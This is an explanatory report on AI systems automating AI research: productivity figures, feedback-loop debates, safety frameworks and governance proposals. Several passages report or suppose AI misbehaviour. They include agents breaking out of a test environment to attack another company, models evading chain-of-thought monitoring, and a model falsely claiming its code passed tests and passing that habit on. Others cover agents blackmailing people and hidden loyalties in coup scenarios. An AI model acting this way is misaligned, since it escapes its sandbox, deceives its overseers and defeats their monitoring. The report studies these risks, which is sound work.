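# AI that speeds up its own development: whether it creates a feedback loop, and what developers have done about it

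## How AI is used to build AI

AI research and development (R&D) automation means handing some or all of the work of AI research and engineering to AI systems. The companies that build the most capable models already use AI systems every day to write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments for the next generation of models. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

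Using AI to build AI draws attention because better AI can do more AI research, which can produce better AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for concern, drawn from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with company researchers, officials and academics. As AI systems take over more of the research, people will probably understand and control less of it. And if progress speeds up, everyone from company executives to legislators will have less time to notice a new capability and respond. The participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme versions of these scenarios are.

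### The stages of the work

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Current ones are very large neural networks, which developers train in two broad steps. Pre-training teaches the network to predict text, using an enormous collection of it. Post-training turns the result into something people can use, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in simulated settings called environments, and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. A full training run is too expensive to risk on an untested idea, so researchers try ideas on a small scale first and carry over the ones that work.

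OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of AI use inside the company, lists the steps that must succeed to improve a model. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process.

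Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, but its closest entry to "AI researcher" is too vague to help much. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, therefore divides the work of a frontier AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. OpenAI has since used the six phases to sort what its researchers ask of coding agents, which are AI systems that take a goal and then write, run and correct code over many steps.

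The first phase, Decide, covers what to work on, what to continue, and where to put people and computing power. Suppose a researcher suspects that longer debugging exercises in training would make a model better at finding faults in unfamiliar code. Somebody has to judge whether to spend a week on several hundred chips testing this hunch when forty others could use them. People still do nearly all of this. OpenAI found that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. That measure is limited, since a decision can take one sentence and the code that follows from it ten thousand lines. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), a similar account from the developer of the Claude models, also identifies such decisions as the remaining human advantage.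 This advantage is usually called research taste, meaning judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

Designing an experiment to test the hunch means deciding which small model to train, what to compare that model with, and what outcome would count against the idea. AI and people share this work, and how they divide it is changing. In one project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Claude agents designed every experiment.

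Developers use AI heavily in the Build phase, which covers code and datasets. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing. AI also makes training material. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of one company reported using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than one person could have written. People specify what they want and still often have to correct the agent. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

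Run means executing training and test runs, maintaining the hardware and keeping finished models available to users. Large runs can fail for obscure reasons, and agents have become good at finding them. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting, which the company would have expected to take two to three days. At OpenAI, one team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. People still supervise runs and decide whether to stop or continue them.

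AI systems now do much of the routine grading involved in analyzing results. Researchers use language models on a massive scale to judge other models' output, both to score solutions and to filter training data. People still do the harder analysis. For example, if debugging exercises raise a model's test score, someone must work out whether the model got better at debugging or only at the test.

The last phase, Communicate, covers sharing findings, feedback, status and decisions. It has the least published evidence of any phase, though OpenAI saw agent use grow in every category of research work between January and August 2026. Some of this work may disappear. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need to write memos if they have other ways of passing on what they learned. Some communication between people is disappearing too, as they take small requests to an agent instead of a colleague.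 One Anthropic employee described each of these requests as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* helps explain how the work could change so much while people kept making the decisions. The eight researchers who described their jobs for the study in 2024 generally said that they came up with hypotheses quickly and spent most of their time on implementation, which is the part coding agents took over first.

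### Automation, feedback loop and recursive self-improvement

Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D as automation, including a chatbot that saves a researcher an hour of coding. A feedback loop exists only if the improved AI does research that leads to still better AI, which then does more of the research. The end point is recursive self-improvement (often "RSI"), in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help, and the successor does the same.

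Automating engineers' chores creates a feedback loop only if the next model arrives sooner or is better as a result. A loop can exist without recursive self-improvement. People might still choose every research direction while AI does the rest, and each new model might make the next round somewhat quicker. Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading this way, and writes that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. A loop also doesn't have to make progress accelerate indefinitely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes cases in which progress only speeds up by some multiple, and others in which the gains quickly fade.

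Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most expected a gradual progression through three stages: tools that speed up people's research, then AI that handles whole sub-tasks under human direction, then AI that runs complete research cycles alone. Their predictions roughly agreed up to the point where AI becomes an autonomous developer, and diverged after it.

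People use terms such as "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) loosely, which causes confusion. OpenAI reports its agents' growing workload as progress toward "full RSI", which implies that there is also a partial kind. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to distinguish RSI from routine AI development. A company that announces progress toward RSI may have automated a great deal and still be some way from a system that can build its successor.

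### Uplift and the pace of progress

Uplift is how much more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast the capabilities of the best models rise over time. The two are easy to confuse, but a large uplift can come with a much smaller increase in the pace of progress.

When AI speeds up only part of a project, the remaining work limits how much faster the whole project can go. A team might need ten weeks to turn an idea for an improvement into a finished model, with four weeks spent writing code and six spent reviewing it and waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the coding takes one week and the project takes seven instead of ten, so the project is only about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave six weeks, a speed-up of less than 1.7 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p*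 of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Human review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic as its engineers produced more code. The typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI likewise expects its overall progress to grow more slowly than its output of code and experiments. These limits can change, though. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read proposed changes before they are merged, and a team that can write code with less effort may try ideas it would once have skipped.

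### Compute and software progress

The weeks of waiting in the example are partly a matter of compute, the computing power that developers use to train models and run experiments. Models improve because developers buy more compute and because they get more out of it through software progress, which means better algorithms, data and training methods. "Effective compute" is one way to measure both on a single scale. A new method that reaches the same prediction error with half the computation counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

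An AI agent can rewrite a training algorithm in an afternoon, but a chip factory takes years to build. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* therefore separates a software feedback loop, in which AI improves algorithms, data and post-training, from loops in which AI improves chip technology or increases chip production. The software loop could start soonest because it needs no new factories.

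AI-assisted research still needs chips for its experiments. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, as their use of agents grew. But the company's stock of compute had also grown significantly, so agents cannot account for the whole increase.

### Internal use and safety frameworks

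Developers often use a new model in their own research and engineering before releasing it to the public. Because of this internal use, a feedback loop could run for some time on models that outsiders have never seen. Of the 25 researchers in the study by Field and colleagues, 17 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to stay increasingly inside companies or governments. The reasons they gave most often were that a release would help competitors and that serving the public takes up compute the company could use for research. The main counterargument was that developers need revenue and investors, and an unreleased model brings in neither.

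Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. These policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework. For example, in August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that the company's Astra model might have "critical" cyberattack abilities, the framework's highest level, so OpenAI restricted its own researchers' work on Astra to research environments with higher security. Several developers also set thresholds for the ability to automate AI research.

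### From speculation to company goal

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could then do the same. Good wrote that the result would be an "intelligence explosion", and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He assumed that each round would succeed about as well as the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later examined that assumption, asking how much is gained by putting thought into better thinking, and whether the gains grow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the scenario to a wide readership. The AI researcher François Chollet was among those who rejected it, arguing that diminishing returns and other constraints would hold such a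 process back.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says it has met the first goal, with a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that recursive self-improvement (RSI) seemed to have become OpenAI's "new AGI", a reference to artificial general intelligence, the company's long-stated aim. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) explained that he had "reluctantly" come to estimate at least a 60% chance that AI R&D with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028.

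By September 2026, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the same paper as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who have warned of its dangers. The paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), asks governments to prepare for the possibility that years of AI progress might fit into months. Its argument depends more on the number of AI workers than on any single system being brilliant. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and copies of an AI system could add the equivalent of millions more, according to GovAI's summary of the paper. OpenAI says it is pursuing automated research partly because automated researchers could also work on safety, but concedes that it does not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI".

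## Four views of the feedback loop and what to do about it

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that AI now does much of the work of building AI. People disagree about how far this will go, what could go wrong and who should act. Some want a way to slow the process down worldwide. Others want to build automated researchers but keep people in charge of them. Skeptics expect the feedback loop to stay modest, and a fourth group worries most about who will control it. These views overlap. OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, is building an automated researcher and also hopes the industry will slow down.

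### The world needs a way to slow down

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) for the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic. They respond to the objection that there is no loop while people still choose the problems, since that choice may be the part that matters most. They reply that big ideas like the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Favaro and Clark say Claude is already good at this. So even if Claude never acquires research taste, a researcher who only sets directions and leaves the rest to Claude can steer far more work than before. They add that models may eventually learn taste too, as they learned to explain why a joke is funny.

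Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In one, progress stalls. The exponential curves in their report may be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. Adding compute and data may not produce good research judgment, in which case the field would need another idea as important as the Transformer. Or chip factories and power grids may not expand fast enough. They argue that a great deal would change even if AI stayed at its mid-2026 level. In the first weeks of a security effort called Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and patching them became slower than finding them. But Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely, because every capability they can measure has so far followed the same curve.

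In the future they consider most likely, AI does most of the development work while people choose directions and judge results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000, or even 100,000. Governments could use the same productivity to watch whole populations, and propagandists could tailor their manipulation to each person. There would still be bottlenecks, but in different places. Anthropic's staff already come up with far more projects than the company can pursue.

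The remaining future is full recursive self-improvement. The pace would depend on compute and the discovery of more efficient ways to use it, and people would mostly check the work of a growing "virtual lab" run by AI systems. Favaro and Clark are least certain in this future about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The models might solve problems that people could not, or be wise enough to stop. Or the occasional misbehavior of today's models might become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control. Favaro and Clark add that people may fail to build the tools needed to find out which of these is happening.

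The most immediate fear behind this case is that AI will advance faster than it can be tested. New models used to arrive every six to nine months and then began arriving every three or four, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay in the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In Ball's most conservative scenario for automated research, a noticeably better model arrives every month or two. A company that needs six weeks to test a model can finish in time on a four-month cycle, but on a monthly cycle it would have the next model before it had finished testing the last one. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises a similar worry about governments, which might recognize a new ability in cyberattacks or weapons development too late to build defenses or coordinate with other countries.

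Another fear is that a model will pass its faults on to its successor. Suppose a model occasionally reports that its code works when it hasn't run the tests. If it also writes and grades its successor's training exercises, it may reward the same habit, and the successor may do it more often. People would be less likely to catch this as they handed over more of the process. Favaro and Clark present this compounding as a possibility and offer no measurements of it.

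Loss of control could follow from either problem. If AI systems with unintended goals were doing research that people could no longer follow, anyone who wanted to stop them would depend on those same systems to find out what was going on. Harm could also occur without full automation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* points out that a rogue employee could use a company's internal AI agents to do damage.

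Favaro and Clark therefore want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that alignment research and institutions can catch up. They don't think one company can provide that option, because another developer would take the lead if it stopped. They also think a badly designed slowdown could help the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic continues to automate its own research, but expects it would pause frontier development if the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

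### Build an automated researcher and keep people in charge

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI published its account of AI use inside the company alongside *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). Based on internal results, Pachocki strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

Much of the essay is a warning. Developers make a large model by repeating a simple optimization step many times with an enormous amount of compute, not by designing it in detail. They then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. Large training runs are experiments, and some surprise the people who run them.

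Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. A model with goal alignment tries to do what someone asks. A model with value alignment holds to general principles, such as honesty, even when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. Pachocki cares more about value alignment in the long run, and thinks its central difficulty is generalization. Developers can train a model on only some situations, but they need it to behave well in all the others, whether or not it believes anyone is watching.

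Developers have two main ways of training for this, and Pachocki finds weaknesses in both. The first is to reward good behavior during reinforcement learning, using an AI judge that compares each action with a set of written principles. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Pachocki, the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of their training. The second way is to build on examples of good behavior in the text a model first learns from. But if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to adapt its well-meaning reasoning to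 whatever achieves the goal.

Because neither method is reliable, developers need to see what their models are doing. OpenAI relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. It rewards the outcome and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the company's ability to rely on this method "is progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

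Pachocki argues for continuing to build more powerful AI because safety methods have tended to come out of general AI progress. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when developers built models that reason in text. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalize, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. An automated AI researcher could work on this kind of problem. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics in particular, but has not made that a priority because automated alignment research is more urgent.

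Pachocki's strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is defense. AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and some people will use them maliciously. He also expects some agents to pursue their own goals and to trick or blackmail people into helping them. Defenders would need powerful, well-aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. Competition is another reason, because OpenAI believes a company must automate research to stay at the frontier.

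Even so, Pachocki warns that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He recommends steering automated research toward alignment and monitoring, while coordinating to slow down where confidence in safety falls short. He also wants today's voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce. In its company post, OpenAI gives reasons to develop automated researchers, but adds that these don't make rapid recursive self-improvement a goal worth pursuing.

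Kahn calls the argument from defense circular, since the proposed defense against the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. That's a little unfair, because a defender who gets a strong model first can patch software before anyone attacks it, as in Project Glasswing. But each new model brings new dangers that call for a still stronger defense, so a developer following this argument alone would never have a reason to stop building stronger models.

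A more serious difficulty is that, as Pachocki himself observes, current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. It's much harder to measure whether a model would behave well if it thought nobody was watching than to measure whether a training program runs faster. An automated researcher may therefore speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. People would also have to check its safety results while their main monitoring tool was getting weaker. OpenAI concedes that it can't assume safety will keep pace.

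### The loop is real but bounded

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known statement of a calmer view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They argue that someone has to turn a better model into useful products, and then hospitals, courts and companies have to change how they work, so even a dramatic speed-up inside an AI company would reach the rest of the world slowly. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they oppose drastic controls aimed at preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

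Other skeptics doubt that the speed-up inside the companies will be so dramatic. Ball, who is not a skeptic, explains their reasoning in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. Much AI research is slow work on small improvements in efficiency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that together they amount to about 400% a year at a single company. If ten times as many researchers found ten times as much, the figure would be 4,000%, but Ball thinks this unlikely because people may already be finding most of the practical improvements, and returns often diminish. Many automated researchers might then raise the figure only to 800%, or 480%.

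Some of the work also happens outside computers. Robots that could do any physical job might need vast new recordings of how people see and move, and an AI researcher can't collect those by writing code. If compute stays scarce, people will keep arguing over whose experiments get it. Ball thinks office politics will be much harder to automate than programming.

Field and colleagues heard similar doubts from AI researchers, who gave technical reasons for skepticism about explosive growth in 16 of 25 interviews. Eleven discussed limits on compute, and five discussed limits on data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which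 is which. Models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, so exceptional ideas may be especially hard for them. A researcher at a frontier company objected to the idea that self-improvement doesn't exist until one day somebody gets it working, and saw the process as "much more gradual".

A bounded feedback loop can still be fast. Ball's scenario of a better model every month or two is the pessimistic one for people who believe in automated research. Ball also warns that most people might not notice the change, just as a bystander can hardly tell a car going 200 miles per hour from one going 300. Pundits might then conclude that automation had changed nothing.

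Favaro and Clark largely agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the world outside the laboratory, writing that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. For most people, these bottlenecks would set the pace of change even if AI were fully building itself. But some harms can happen before institutions adapt. An attacker can use a new model to break into a hospital's computers long before the hospital has worked out how to use one for its patients. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to benefit from the same tools, which is plausible where someone is able to install the patches, but keeping up is hard when ten thousand vulnerabilities are found in a few weeks.

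### The danger lies in who controls the loop

Even an AI system that did exactly what it was told could be dangerous if only a few people gave the orders. Pachocki worries about a world in which a handful of people with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts.

Researchers at Forethought worked out the most extreme version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse, resign or talk to the press. AI systems could replace those helpers. Whoever trains the systems could make them loyal to a single leader, openly or through a hidden loyalty that the systems pass on to their successors. A group with sole access to the best models would also have abilities in strategy and hacking that nobody else could match. The feedback loop makes this worse because it could turn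 a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. A former researcher at a frontier company described to Field and colleagues a "winner-take-all" contest in which the first company to automate its research gains permanent control over the future of AI.

Secrecy would help such a group. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, focused on secrecy in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A company that kept its best models to itself could build up economic power that no democratic institution had a chance to check. A misaligned system could also gain influence inside the company without outsiders knowing that the system existed.

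Governments might abuse this power as well, which makes it hard to say who should keep it in check. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, has worried about both dangers. In June 2026, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Ball would lead a new OpenAI team on frontier policy and internal governance. Before that, he had told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that dangerous imbalances of power could arise if AI companies reached "$50 trillion market caps".

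Ball also fears a government monopoly. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), Ball said this could lead to "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective" under any president. Ball argues that a society learns to handle a new technology because millions of people try it and react, and that a small circle of officials who know little about frontier AI would make more fragile decisions. One example was a US program of voluntary testing before release, with classified details and intelligence agencies mostly in charge. Officials could then be testing models that the public doesn't know about against standards that it can't read.

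*Radical Optionality*, a paper on governing AI under extreme uncertainty, shares this concern. It is "basically convinced" of a significant risk that governments will take control of AI development, according to Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026). It considers the powers it proposes for governments too slight to invite abuse. Clark is less sure, since a motivated government can often turn a mild power into a much more forceful one.

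In February 2026 Ball said that the United States was relying mostly on faith in the AI companies. No rules set safety standards for frontier models, require special tests of AI systems that other AI systems have engineered, or limit what companies may do with the results. Ball still opposed introducing such standards at that time, arguing that officials would probably design them badly and might make safety worse. Ball also argued that better AI would soon change what standards could achieve and what people would want from them.

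Ball wanted independent checks instead. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. Neither law includes a way to verify in advance that a company follows its published plan. Ball compared this to requiring financial statements from companies in a world without auditors. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53. Ball, who was advising an organization drafting a report on the law, took no position on the accusation, but pointed out that people were arguing about it on social media because no trusted institution existed to settle it.

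Under Ball's proposal, private expert organizations would check whether AI companies keep their safety promises and publish their findings. They could also report to the government on how automated research affects jobs, competition and national security. Federal agencies would oversee these organizations. The proposal might not need a new law, since insurers could refuse to cover AI companies that failed the checks. Ball acknowledges that the checks might cost too much for new companies or become mere paperwork, and that the industry might capture the organizations.

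Ball disclosed an unpaid advisory role at a verification institute and a small stake in an AI insurance startup, and later joined one of the companies that verifiers would examine. The auditing analogy doesn't depend on those interests, but it has a gap. Verifiers could show whether a company follows its own policy, but they couldn't stop it from keeping its best model for itself if the policy allows that.

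Others want more of the expertise inside government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would advise senior officials and AI companies directly. Ball prefers private organizations because governments struggle to hire experts and to buy and use technology. IFP is trying to fix that weakness.

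### How 25 researchers divided

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers about most of these questions. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, and four others had previously. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most saw it as a risk that amplifies others, because whatever someone fears from advanced AI would arrive sooner. This idea came up in 18 interviews. In 17, people worried that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two people clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively.

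Concentrated power was a minority concern, raised in six interviews, although the paper's abstract lists it among the most frequent. The paper is also inconsistent about internal use. The figure of 17 researchers who expected more of it comes from the abstract. In the results section, 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what companies would do, and half of them expected companies to keep their research-capable models internal. The questions may have differed slightly, but the lower figure makes the expectation look much less like a consensus.

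Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and the researcher who objected to the all-or-nothing picture worked at a frontier company.

The two groups also work in very different cultures. Company researchers said they regularly discuss self-improvement, with their leaders' encouragement. One doctoral student said that people who raise the subject in universities risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers thought academics had missed how quickly the field was moving, and recalled earlier objections that had turned out to be wrong. Skeptics replied that companies exaggerate to please investors. Some company researchers acknowledged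 that strong believers are more likely to leave a university for a frontier company.

The study can't show how common any of these opinions is among AI researchers, and the participants' reasons are more informative than the number who held each position. Most people invited did not take part. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Some of those contacts came through a training program for AI safety researchers, which also funded the work. Five of the nine academics were doctoral students. Field and colleagues had Claude classify the transcripts for the charts of who held which position.

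### Where the views part

One factual question is whether models can acquire research taste. If they can, they could take over the main job that people still do in AI research, as they have with writing code. Otherwise, people will continue to limit the pace of research, however many agents they direct.

People also disagree about whether a strong loop requires full automation. A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects an intelligence explosion, replied to Ball's February essay that the AI systems of the time sped up AI research by less than 50% overall. The group expects a dramatic acceleration only around the point of full automation, which was probably still some years away. Favaro and Clark expect gains to compound even while people choose the directions. If the overall speed-up stayed modest for years, that would count against their middle scenario but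 fit what the AI Futures Project predicts for the period before full automation.

OpenAI's plan makes the danger worse if automated researchers improve capabilities much faster than they improve alignment and monitoring. Pachocki's evidence on this is mixed so far. The essay describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also reports that the company is losing some of its ability to check this.

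Outsiders may not be able to see any of this in time. Ball expects companies to make their most important decisions about internal use and self-improvement before they release a model. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to affect those decisions.

The researchers in the interview study also disagreed about whether to set "red lines", meaning limits fixed in advance that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One forecaster thought that the more precisely anyone defined such a line, the less it would have to do with the real danger. Another researcher feared that a line would block useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. Those who doubted red lines often preferred mandatory reporting, which would at least let governments see what was happening.

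Reporting alone can't stop anyone, though, and enforcement has its own dangers. Some participants thought enforcing a limit on self-improvement would require authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify. Favaro and Clark want a slowdown that developers can verify across several countries, but an institution that could confirm every large computing cluster had stopped training, and punish operators who hadn't complied, would itself hold a great deal of power over AI.

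## How much faster researchers and engineers work

Any estimate of how much AI speeds up a researcher depends on a guess about how the work would have gone without AI, because nobody can do the same month's work twice. AI companies publish counts of agent use and code, but readers have to make that guess themselves. In surveys, the researchers make it. Experiments come closest to removing the guess because they compare work done with and without AI, but they are small and go out of date quickly.

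### How long agents run

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on coding agents, at the prices the company charges outside customers. Those in the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. In June, median agent use in the research department was already 56 times what it had been in November 2025, according to a separate OpenAI account of agents across the company.

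Spending on this scale suggests that OpenAI finds agents worth having, but it is weak evidence of how much they help. The company presumably pays less than its own list prices, and a frontier researcher's time is so expensive that even a small gain could justify the spending.

OpenAI also compared its agents' total running time with the hours of human labor in its research organization. Until June, the agents' total was lower. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that is 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, spread over agents that run in parallel and the agents they start. These figures don't measure research progress, because six hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as six hours spent finding a serious bug.

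One of OpenAI's measures is closer to results. An AI classifier reviewed researchers' requests, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help. An agent that completes an eight-hour task saves less than eight hours if someone has to notice its mistakes and explain how to fix them. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which may include some of the messiest work.

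### From more code to more research

Anthropic's best-known figures track the share of its merged code that Claude writes. That share rose from a low single-digit percentage before the Claude Code agent launched in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, and some of the remaining lines came from other software, not people. But these shares don't measure how much faster engineers work. An engineer who spends as long instructing Claude and checking its work as it would have taken to write the code saves no time, even if Claude writes every line.

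The eightfold rise in code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026 is more informative. Output was flat from 2021 through 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, and that many of its staff now consider Claude's code about as good as human code, though not all agree. But the company itself considers the eightfold figure too high as a measure of productivity.

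Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research as a whole. The estimate is a personal one, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. The simplest version treats research output as a combination of code and everything else:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked. If code grows eightfold and other work doesn't grow, output grows by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

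Kwa estimates that the uplift would still be about 2.75 even if extra code is worth little without more of the other work. In that case, researchers would have moved time from coding to the other work, and for their code to have grown eightfold anyway, each hour of coding would have to produce about 23 times as much as before. If code can largely replace other work, researchers would spend most of their time on it, and the estimate rises only to about 2.9. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the code that matters most.

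The share of time spent coding makes a much bigger difference. By the same formula, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share but uses 50% throughout.

The value of a line of code can also change. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is about 1.8 times as wordy as human code, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier. So most of the later rise to eight times must have another cause.

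Some of the new code may not be very useful. Kwa describes colleagues at METR who had AI redo a project's entire statistical method just for one sanity check. People may also spend more time coding because working with agents is fun. Taking this into account, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 at Anthropic from coding agents alone, not counting any help with reading, writing or planning. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not doubled its overall pace of progress, since that pace also depends on compute.

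OpenAI's record number of experiments per person is harder to interpret, partly because its compute grew too. Agents may also make it easy to launch experiments that a researcher would once have thought through and dropped.

### Work that would not have happened otherwise

AI changes which tasks people take on, so estimates of how much it speeds up work depend on which tasks are compared. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who divides the day equally between documents and pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. A document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. AI then cuts the pull request to one hour but doesn't help with documents. In ten hours, the engineer used to produce five documents and one pull request, and now produces five of each.

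| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix: 5 documents, 1 pull request | 10 | 6 | 1.7 |
| New mix: 5 documents, 5 pull requests | 30 | 10 | 3 |

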